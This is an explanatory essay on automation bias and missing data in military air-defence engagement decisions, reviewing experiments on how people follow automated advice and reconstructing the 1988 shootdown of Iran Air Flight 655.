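# Automation bias and missing data in military engagement decisions

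## Automation bias and what an operator can see

In modern air defence, the operator who decides whether to fire at an aircraft usually sees it only as a symbol on a screen. Suppose the symbol stands for something 60 kilometres from a warship and closing at 800 kilometres an hour. Next to the symbol are a number, an altitude, a speed and the label "hostile", and the ship's software has put the object at the top of a list of threats. Almost everything the operator knows about the object has passed through software. The aircraft will be overhead in about four and a half minutes, and before then the operator has to make an engagement decision, which is a decision whether to fire on a particular object or person.

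When an engagement decision goes wrong, one common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. That explanation is sometimes correct, but an operator can also search thoroughly, weigh the evidence well and still shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft (called fratricide in military reports) because the evidence on the screen was incomplete, repetitive or false. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the operator could see, which depends on how the symbol representing the aircraft got onto the screen.

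### From sensor to approval

The process starts with a radar echo, which gives a direction and a distance. A series of echoes gives a course and a speed. An echo usually carries little information about the type of aircraft and none about who is aboard or what they intend, so a good deal of information is missing before any software runs.

Software or a person then has to judge whether a series of echoes comes from one real object. If so, the object is given a track, which is a running record with a number, position, speed and identity label. The track doesn't show the scatter of the individual returns or the gaps between them, and some tracks are not shown at all. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based combat system, has a setting that removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false returns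 such as weather. This is sensible because a cluttered screen is also dangerous, but operators can't question the removal of a track if they don't know it happened.

Most ships and missile batteries also receive reports from radars elsewhere. Track correlation is how the system determines whether reports from different sensors refer to the same object. If the software merges two aircraft into one track, data about one of them end up attached to the other. If it splits one aircraft into two tracks, an aircraft already identified as friendly also appears as a second, unidentified one. In both cases the symbols on the operator's display look normal. Correlation is part of data fusion, which Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define as filtering raw information from disparate sources and grouping it before anyone sees it.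 If two radars report different altitudes for an aircraft, the operator will often see only one altitude and no sign of the discrepancy.

The next element is the identity label, which marks an aircraft as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Both Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, can assign it automatically from the aircraft's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a radio query. The evidence behind a label varies greatly in quality. Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as a visual sighting or a recognised electronic signature. Procedural identification relies on conduct. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridor, altitude and time counts as friendly, while one that strays, and that nobody has otherwise identified, may count as hostile, even though a lost airliner can break the same rule as an attacking bomber. Once the label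 is on the screen, the operator may be unable to tell from the symbol which kind of identification produced it or how confident anyone was in it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) directs units to identify and label a track and pass the information on as fast as they can, by datalink, voice or text. It also urges "great caution" with autonomous identification because of the risk of friendly fire. Speed has a military purpose, but it also means that a label can reach other units well before the reasons for it. Those units may not all see the same identity information, because their data links and displays differ.

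If there are several tracks, software ranks them by preset parameters and may recommend which to engage. In attacks on ground targets, decision-support systems play the equivalent role, sorting data and making recommendations while a person formally decides. These recommendations mainly leave out alternatives, such as innocent explanations for the items on a list of threats.

The last step is human approval, under rules of engagement that state when forces may shoot. One person can have the authority to assign an identity, another to prepare an attack and a third to fire. The officer at this last step only approves or refuses the shot, and may therefore depend on a label that someone on another ship assigned.

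Not all of this compression is bad design. Cummings and her co-authors report preliminary trials in which military personnel matched missiles to missions with two kinds of display. Participants generally found that the detailed display gave them too much work and that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem. The important factor in an engagement decision is data visibility, which is how much of the data behind a system's output the operator can see in the time available. A record three menus away is therefore highly visible to an analyst who has an afternoon, but almost invisible to an operator who has a minute.

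### What a missing IFF reply means

The radio query is called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ship or at the battery sends a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Military transponders can answer in an encrypted mode that an enemy should not be able to imitate. Airliners carry civil transponders, which reply to a different query with a four-digit code and usually an altitude.

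A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because there is no reply that means "foe". The transponder may be broken or switched off, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, the airframe may block the antenna in a turn, or the interrogator may be faulty. A civil aircraft cannot answer the encrypted query at all. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), which sets out joint procedures for the US services, covers situations that hinder the use of Mode 4, the encrypted mode of the time. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning, and in the next instruction tells the trainee that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

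The assumption that a silent aircraft is hostile is more reliable when a larger share of the traffic is hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 aircraft cross a sector, and 10 are hostile and never give a recognised reply. One in ten of the other 90 also fails to give one. Of the 19 silent aircraft, 10 are hostile, so the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is 10/19, or about 53%. If only one of the 100 aircraft is hostile, about ten harmless aircraft are silent for every hostile one, and the probability drops to roughly 9%. The operator's screen looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show the share of hostile aircraft in the traffic.

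### Bias, error and complacency

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Applying that definition requires first deciding how much reliance was justified, and after a disaster any reliance looks excessive. The definition given at the start avoids this problem because it depends on whether the person looked for evidence and weighed it, or accepted the output instead of looking. Under that definition, a person can show automation bias and still be right because the machine happened to be right, and can also be wrong without showing it.

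Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is the commission error, which is acting on wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence or without checking it. In a non-military example, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system reported shortfalls at local branches, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted despite substantial evidence against the system's figures.

An operator makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver-assistance software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who should have been watching the road, did not avoid the trailer.

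Complacency is different because it is a habit and need not lead to an error. It means checking an automated system too rarely, usually because the system has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. In the weeks before that crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and praised it in an email. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He had stopped checking the system, although nothing worse than missed exits happened to him.

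At a weapons console, a commission error can be hard to tell apart afterwards from a careful decision based on a wrong label, because both leave a record of a label, a short interval and a launch. Suppose the operator in the opening example fires, and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. If the altitude readout showed a steady climb that did not fit an attack, and the operator ignored it or never looked, that is a commission error. If the operator checked all the available information and found nothing that contradicted the label, the shot is not a commission error. A useful test is to ask whether an ideally careful person with the same screen and the same amount of time would also have fired. If so, automation bias is not needed to explain the shot.

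### Three gaps in the data

A careful person can fail in that seat for at least three reasons.

The system, or somebody connected to it, may hold data the operator cannot see. An airline's flight plan may sit in an air traffic database that a ship has no link to. Another unit may have identified an aircraft ten minutes earlier, under a track number that no longer matches the one on the screen. The operator then reasons correctly from what is visible and reaches the wrong answer. More diligence does not help much, because nothing on the screen shows that a fact is missing, and it is hard to ask for information one has no reason to suspect exists.

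Dependent inputs are indications that look like separate evidence but share a source or a fault, and so add less than they seem to. Air defence routinely produces them. For example, units commonly apply the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it, so a display may show four aircraft as hostile on evidence about one. Or a ship assigns a label and sends it out by datalink, a second ship repeats it over the radio, and an officer on the first ship hears what sounds like confirmation. Agreement between independent reports is strong evidence, so a careful officer looks for it. When the reports all repeat one label, that officer may become more overconfident than a careless one, because every attempt to confirm the label turns up another copy of it.

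The remaining gap is false data. The operator may see everything the system holds, from separate sources, and some of it may still be untrue because of a failed sensor, a misaligned radar, enemy deception or an outdated record. Cummings and colleagues describe false targets that appeared on Patriot screens when several batteries operated close together. An operator could inspect such a target in detail without learning that it was false.

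Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that conflict is too harsh, changeable and adversarial for developers to collect fully representative data from it. Autonomous systems may therefore perform worse in use than in testing, and some of their failures will be impossible to anticipate. If that is right, a list of the system's known weak points would still help an operator know what to watch for, but it would be incomplete.

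The gaps can overlap. If a wrong altitude spreads to three displays, the data are both false and dependent. If raw radar data would have exposed the error but were hidden from the operator, that is a third gap. Automation bias can also be present. An operator who never opened the second display was not misled by it, even if it would have shown the same error.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

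Militaries often answer worries about automation by pointing out that a person stays in control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, adapts a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that shows how much that control can vary. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that software suggests. At the third, software selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the lowest, software attacks with no human involvement.

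Aegis and Patriot both offer approval and veto as settings. In the approval setting, which Cummings and colleagues call management by consent, the system picks out threats and a user must engage them by hand. In the veto setting, which they call management by exception, the system fires by itself at whatever meets the set parameters, and a user can only halt it. If the user does nothing, the system fires in the veto setting but not in the approval setting.

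For that reason, approval is probably the right choice when the target could be an airliner, but it may not be against a ballistic missile. Designers offer the veto setting because a missile leaves very little time for a decision, and an operator who hesitates may lose the people the system is there to protect.

Neither role guarantees that anyone has made an informed judgement. A person can approve a shot based on the label alone, and the log will still record human approval. Bode and Watts also argue that the two roles can merge in practice. When a system works at machine speed, the operator has time only to notice a reason against firing, not to build a case for it, so required approval becomes in effect a time-limited veto. The operator also needs grounds to use a veto. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds, which Cummings and colleagues consider too short to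 identify false targets or to establish friend or foe by other means of communication.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2020 that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx ship gun seem to remain under meaningful human control. They work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. This position is reasonable for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, but it applies poorly to systems that also engage aircraft with people in them, where human control depends much more on the override.

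Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is known to fail, have a sufficient grasp of the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of over-trusting it. Training can supply much of the understanding of the system. The other two conditions depend on what data the operator can see, and extra time helps meet them only if there is data to examine. An officer who has an hour to approve a strike on a building but cannot find out how old the information about it is may know as little about what is inside as someone with 15 seconds.

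## Experiments on following automated advice

After a shootdown, investigators have to reconstruct what the software indicated, what other evidence was visible and whether the operator looked at it. Laboratory researchers can set most of this in advance, choosing which advice will be wrong and leaving the evidence against it in plain sight. Most of the early experiments came from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether cockpit computers were creating errors as well as preventing them.

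### False alarms in the simulator

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani had pilots deal with a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used a traditional checklist, and others used an automated one that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist complied, even though cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Of the pilots with the traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake without any automated advice, so the automation can't account for every error in the other group.

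*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a later experiment in which pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, the engine-monitoring display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

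In those answers, given once they had time to think, the pilots rejected the argument for shutting down the engine as a precaution, so by their own standard they had made a commission error. Without the answers, the shutdown would be easy to defend, since losing a healthy engine may be less dangerous than letting a real fire burn.

Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable they held the pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of how accountable they were held, were more likely to check the automation. This is weak evidence that a sense of responsibility improves checking, because the researchers found the pattern afterwards and had not controlled which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

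Experiments on students allowed larger samples and a proper comparison group. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes five. In one, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and the button to press. The aid missed six events, and on six others its directive contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right.

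Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it missed, while students without an aid failed to respond to an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same six. This is the clearest evidence of omission errors in the early work, because the events and gauges were identical and only the aid differed. Students followed the aid's wrong directives 65% of the time (an average of 3.92 of 6). Only one of the 39 students in that analysis never followed a wrong directive, and 46% followed five or six.

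The students evidently left the checking to the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. Students who thought a larger share of its directives were wrong made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), and those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more (0.66).

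In another of the studies, Skitka tested whether a second person would help. The 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, with the co-pilot helping to watch for events while working through multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students flying alone. Neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor displaying "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of 6 under the standard instructions to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors.

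A second officer at a weapons console may therefore add less protection than expected, at least if both officers are watching the same display. The result doesn't support much more than that, because the participants were student pairs who had just met rather than trained crews, and the co-pilots had no instrument of their own that could have contradicted the aid. A parallel study with professional pilots also found the errors in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

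### Failing to look, or looking and deferring

In the seconds before the shutdown, the pilots who received the false fire alarm may never have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked and decided that the computer was right. Cummings's definition of automation bias, in a 2004 paper on decision aids for time-critical military tasks, covers both possibilities. She writes that it occurs when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" because they accept a computer-generated solution as correct.

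In time-critical work, it is especially hard to tell whether an operator who does not search for more information is relying too much on the computer or running out of time, because searching uses up the time left for the decision. Checking a recommended plan also takes longer than checking an alarm. A pilot can compare a fire warning with a temperature gauge, but an officer who doubts a proposed match of missiles to targets may have to work out part of the problem again.

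Jovchevski and colleagues call the two patterns weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, while in the strong form they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and regard the strong form as an unwarranted transfer of trust from the person to the machine. In both cases, they count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available.

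Skitka's other three studies tried to find out which pattern explains commission errors. Students read a scenario in which a computer and some gauges disagreed, were given a figure for how reliable each was, and chose which to follow. Seventy students read an aircraft scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01 for the aircraft scenario, −0.01 among 69 students who read about a car with a possible engine fault, and 0.04 among 61 who read about a nuclear reactor. When one source in the aircraft scenario was more reliable, most students chose it.

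Skitka concluded that people do not discount other evidence because a computer disagrees with it, and that the simulator errors came from a failure to check. That is probably right for many of those errors, but the evidence is indirect. Telling students that the gauges are right 90% of the time and the computer 50% practically gives them the answer. The averages also hide some disagreement, because students in the aircraft scenario fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and one towards the gauges. Eye-tracking, or a log of which displays a person opened, would be a much better test of whether people failed to check than a scenario on paper.

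Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work by Skitka's group in which all the relevant data were easy to see, and a belief that computers are better decision-makers strongly predicted compliance with wrong recommendations. The link was much weaker in a study from 2000 that demanded more vigilance. This suggests that belief in the machine is the main reason people follow wrong advice when contrary evidence is in plain view, and that effort and attention matter more when they have to look for it.

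In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source called for action, whether that was the computer or the gauges. In the simulator, the aid nearly always recommended action, while the gauges often implied that none was needed, so Skitka reversed these roles for half of the students. In the reactor scenario, students tended to follow the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). The tendency was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity.

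Air defence is more like the reactor than the aircraft, because software recommends an engagement and ignoring a real attack could kill the crew. An officer who fires on a weakly supported hostile label may be guarding against that outcome, and might have fired just as readily if a lookout had shouted a warning. If so, counting the shot as automation bias would mistake a preference the officer already had for an effect of the software.

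### Expertise, training and workload

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, became the standard synthesis of this research. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of trusting a system more than its performance warrants. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They argued that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. They also found that bias is greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis, and that it increases when users get no indication of the aid's confidence level in each case.

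The claim about expertise has held up, though experience doesn't always have the same effect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced were more likely to follow it. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator, however, experienced pilots made more omission errors. One possible reason is that radiologists learn from years of reading mammograms to form their own opinion, which they can compare with the computer's, while pilots in automated cockpits mostly learn that the automation works. If so, long experience at a missile console would not by itself protect an operator much, especially one who has rarely seen the system fail.

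Instruction can reduce automation bias but not remove it entirely, so the claim that training "cannot prevent" the bias is correct only in the sense that some of it remains. In Skitka's crew study, students who learned about both kinds of error still followed 43% of the wrong directives, while students given the standard instructions followed 64%.

Later evidence has weakened the claim about workload. A review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan, so divided attention is not necessary for it. Checking an automated reading takes effort even when there is nothing else to do, and people may be avoiding that effort. A very heavy workload, by contrast, can make checking impossible. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error due to an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias,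 even if contrary evidence was on the screen. An investigator of such an error then has to ask who set the workload.

Most of this evidence concerns alarms, checklists and diagnostic aids, and may not fully apply to newer systems. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) found that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven work was still limited.

### Identifying aircraft: the public and West Point cadets

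The largest experiment on a military judgement is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were representative in seven countries and urban in China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by comparing its wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each limited to 10 or 7 seconds, with some of the features partly or wholly hidden.

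Horowitz and Kahn compared each respondent's answers before and after receiving advice. The respondent first made an identification, then usually saw a recommendation and could keep or change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn attributed the recommendation to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described that source as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random. These combinations gave eight conditions. In a ninth, the respondent received no advice and could not revise the answer.

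People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is more reliable. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

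The well-informed end of that curve is less reliable than the sample size suggests. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the factual questions about AI correctly. Those questions made up one fifth of the index of AI background, and familiarity and experience made up the rest. A high score therefore mostly identifies people who had heard about AI, used it or written code, few of whom could show they understood how it works.

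In May 2025 researchers ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer. It counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and failing to switch to a correct one as algorithm aversion.

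Automation bias occurred in 3.9% of the cadets' trials (20 of 516) and 9.0% of the public's (143 of 1,592). A separate regression covered only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, and knowledge of and beliefs about AI. The estimated probability of following that advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%). Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% and 45.1%.

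The round counts cast doubt on the aversion figures, which, taken at face value, mean that people ignored good advice far more often than they fell for bad advice. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of rounds in which the advice contradicted the respondent's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, very close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, and the analysis has 516. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the respondent.

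A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and left the answer alone may have been counted as averse to algorithms. Roughly half of the advice was correct, so an aversion rate of 45% of all rounds would mean that about nine in ten people who received correct advice rejected it. It seems more likely that many of them already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem, that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The automation bias counts are more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started from the right one.

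The gap between cadets and the public looks real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, though they accept that they cannot prove this. The cadets were at an American academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those the course director emailed, and they took part in 2025, while the public survey dates from 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. This is a good answer about people's ability to recognise a tail shape, but their willingness to follow an AI could easily have changed in those three years.

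Across the task, the public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from a human analyst. The cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1% of cases. Neither difference was statistically significant, so most of the switching in these two groups looks like a response to advice in general. The description of the source did affect the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible, which makes the resulting errors harder to call bias.

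### When following the machine is reasonable

The main objection to inferring automation bias directly from these experiments is that someone who always follows a system more accurate than they are will make some errors by following it, but fewer than they would make alone.

Suppose an operator working alone identifies 77% of aircraft correctly, the cadets' average in practice, and an aid identifies 90% correctly. Suppose also that friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common and that the operator and the aid make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 aircraft, the aid will be right and the operator wrong about 20.7 times (0.90 × 23), and the reverse will happen about 7.7 times (0.10 × 77). The aid is therefore right in 73% of their disagreements (20.7 out of 28.4). An operator who switches to the aid's answer at every disagreement raises their accuracy from 77% to 90%, but also changes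 a right answer to a wrong one about 7.7 times. Under the cadet study's scoring, each of those changes would count as automation bias.

The objection is even stronger for the public sample, whose accuracy in the practice rounds averaged 52% on a question with two possible answers. People who are close to guessing should follow almost any adviser who does better than chance. The advice in the experiment was right only about half the time, but the respondents had no way of knowing that, and some had just read that the algorithm had been extensively tested.

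The regression partly addresses this objection by adjusting for accuracy in practice, which did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The gap between cadets and the public remained. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability, and respondents may have misjudged their own. People who underrate themselves will defer too often even if they judge the machine perfectly.

Skitka's first experiment is a harder case for the objection, because the students with an aid had a better option than obeying it blindly. They could use it as a prompt and then look at gauges that they knew to be always right. Blind obedience would still have beaten going without an aid, since it would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, while the average student managed about 84 without an aid and about 89 with one. But students with the aid gained little elsewhere by not looking at the gauges.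 They tracked the target no better than the other group, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. In that setting, following a directive that the gauges contradicted was a mistake by any reasonable standard, even if relying on the aid most of the time was not.

How much an operator should rely on the aid also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the example with 77% and 90%, the operator should accept the aid's identification as the more probable one, but that doesn't mean they should fire. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through, firing makes sense only when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 90%, and here it is 73%. The identification task could not detect cases where an operator was right to accept the software's identification but wrong to act on it, because the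 task required only a label and did not weight the two mistakes differently.

Counting how often people follow wrong advice is therefore not enough to tell bias from sensible deference. A study also has to measure how accurate people are without the aid, how accurate the aid is on the same cases, and how often both are wrong together. It has to establish what people knew about the aid's record, since they could act only on that. It has to record whether they looked at the contrary evidence and estimate how much time and effort looking would have taken. For a decision to fire, it also has to specify how harmful each kind of error is. None of these experiments did all of this. Skitka had the accuracy figures and a fair comparison group but no record of where the students looked. The aircraft task measured individual ability in practice, but its advice was far less accurate than its description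 implied.

The experiments also differ from a weapons console in what people could see. Skitka's students had gauges, the pilots had other fire indicators, and respondents in the aircraft task had the outline of the aircraft, so all of them could compare the advice with something they had observed themselves. Respondents in the aircraft task also learned how well tested their adviser was, but received no reasons for a particular recommendation. An operator looking at a radar track has no aircraft outline to compare with a guide. These studies measure how people weigh advice against their own observations, so they are much weaker evidence about people who have little except the advice.

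### What laboratory tasks lack

No participant in these studies could die or kill anyone by making the wrong choice. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in their course. Fear might make an operator check more carefully or leave them unable to attend to anything but the warning, and an experiment with only course credit at stake can't determine which.

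Wrong advice was also far more common than it would be in a system in military service. About half of the recommendations in the aircraft task were wrong, and in Skitka's first study the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. An operator of a real system may go months without seeing a serious failure. Lyell and Coiera's review found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Laboratory rates may therefore understate how often people would follow a mistake by a system that had nearly always been right, although such a system would make fewer mistakes.

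The tasks also offered few choices. A respondent in the aircraft task could keep an answer or change it. A naval officer can sometimes radio the aircraft, wait for it to come closer or ask another ship, and whether the officer does any of these may be a better measure of reliance on the software than the final decision. The officer also works under a commander, who may want a quick answer or may already have announced what the aircraft is. The cadet study could not test omission errors, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. That is a large gap for air defence, since an aircraft that the software never flags may be the one that attacks.

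The biggest difference between Skitka's simulator and combat is the evidence available for checking the machine. The students knew the simulator's gauges were always right, so anyone who checked them could tell when the automated advice was wrong. In combat, a person who doubts a hostile label may have only false data, or inputs that aren't independent of the label, to check it against.

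## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, then the Navy's most advanced, recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude. The recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, but several of the crew remembered it as descending towards the ship.

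The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. He combined the ship's data tapes with radio recordings, logs and testimony. The tapes do not show what the captain and his two senior officers had on their consoles. According to Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), no one recorded the internal voice circuit on which the crew reported to the captain. The evidence can therefore prove that a spoken report was wrong but cannot always show why someone made it.

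### Seven minutes

Captain Will Rogers's crew was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian boats had fired at the ship's helicopter that morning, and the crew opened fire on a group of the boats at 10:13 Iranian time.

Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, left Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 km) from the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran, so this first label was not based on evidence about the aircraft itself.

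The identification supervisor, who had to work out what each aircraft was, looked at the crew's list of commercial flights. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by a Navy historian, says that a sailor checked the list and reported no such flight, partly because of the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The table compares the Aegis data with what the crew said at the time or recalled afterwards. Fogarty's team had to estimate when some of the recalled events happened.

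| Iranian time | Aegis data | Crew reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft, IFF code 6760 | "Unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, 334 knots, code 6760 only | A military IFF reply; "possible F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Radio warnings give 7,000 ft; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft, 360 knots | A radio warning gives 10,000 ft; some later recall a descent beginning |
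| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude; two people recall 7,700 or 7,800 ft |
| 10:24:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 ft, descending, 445 knots |
| 10:24:43 (impact) | 8 miles, 13,500 ft, 383 knots | Several people recall 6,000 to 8,000 ft at launch or impact |

At 10:21 the officer who oversaw the air picture for Rogers told the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander, who had no live data to check this against, agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. About the same time, another officer jumped up and told Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

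Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar signals from it to support the identification. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the missiles hit 38 seconds later. The airliner was inside its assigned 20-mile-wide corridor, a little over three miles from the centreline.

### The false IFF reply

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 mainly because of one IFF reply. Flight 655's transponder was answering in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, with the code 6760. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported seeing a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code.

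The supervisor saw the reply on a panel separate from the main track data. When an operator selected an aircraft's symbol, the panel showed replies from a window of distance around it. The symbol then moved with the aircraft, but the window stayed in place unless the operator moved it by hand. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His window therefore remained over the airfield while the airliner flew away, and a reply from a military aircraft on the ground would have looked like the airliner's. Such a signal would not normally travel so far, but that day a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them well beyond their usual range.

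Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the Mode II reply, but there is good evidence that it was not Flight 655. Aegis automatically queried aircraft every minute and filed the replies by track, and it recorded only Mode III code 6760 for Flight 655. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment. A second operator, the tactical information coordinator, repeated the query after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply.

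That check could have stopped the error, but its result was less decisive than it looks now. American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use every mode and follow airline routes, so a Mode III reply could also have come from a fighter. The coordinator still believed the aircraft was an F-14.

An operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens, the coordinator repeated the identification over a radio net, and the air warfare officer passed it to the regional commander. Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence team report an F-14. Fogarty believed that the team probably had, but the team denied it. If the denial is correct, the apparent second source may have been the supervisor's announcement, repeated by others.

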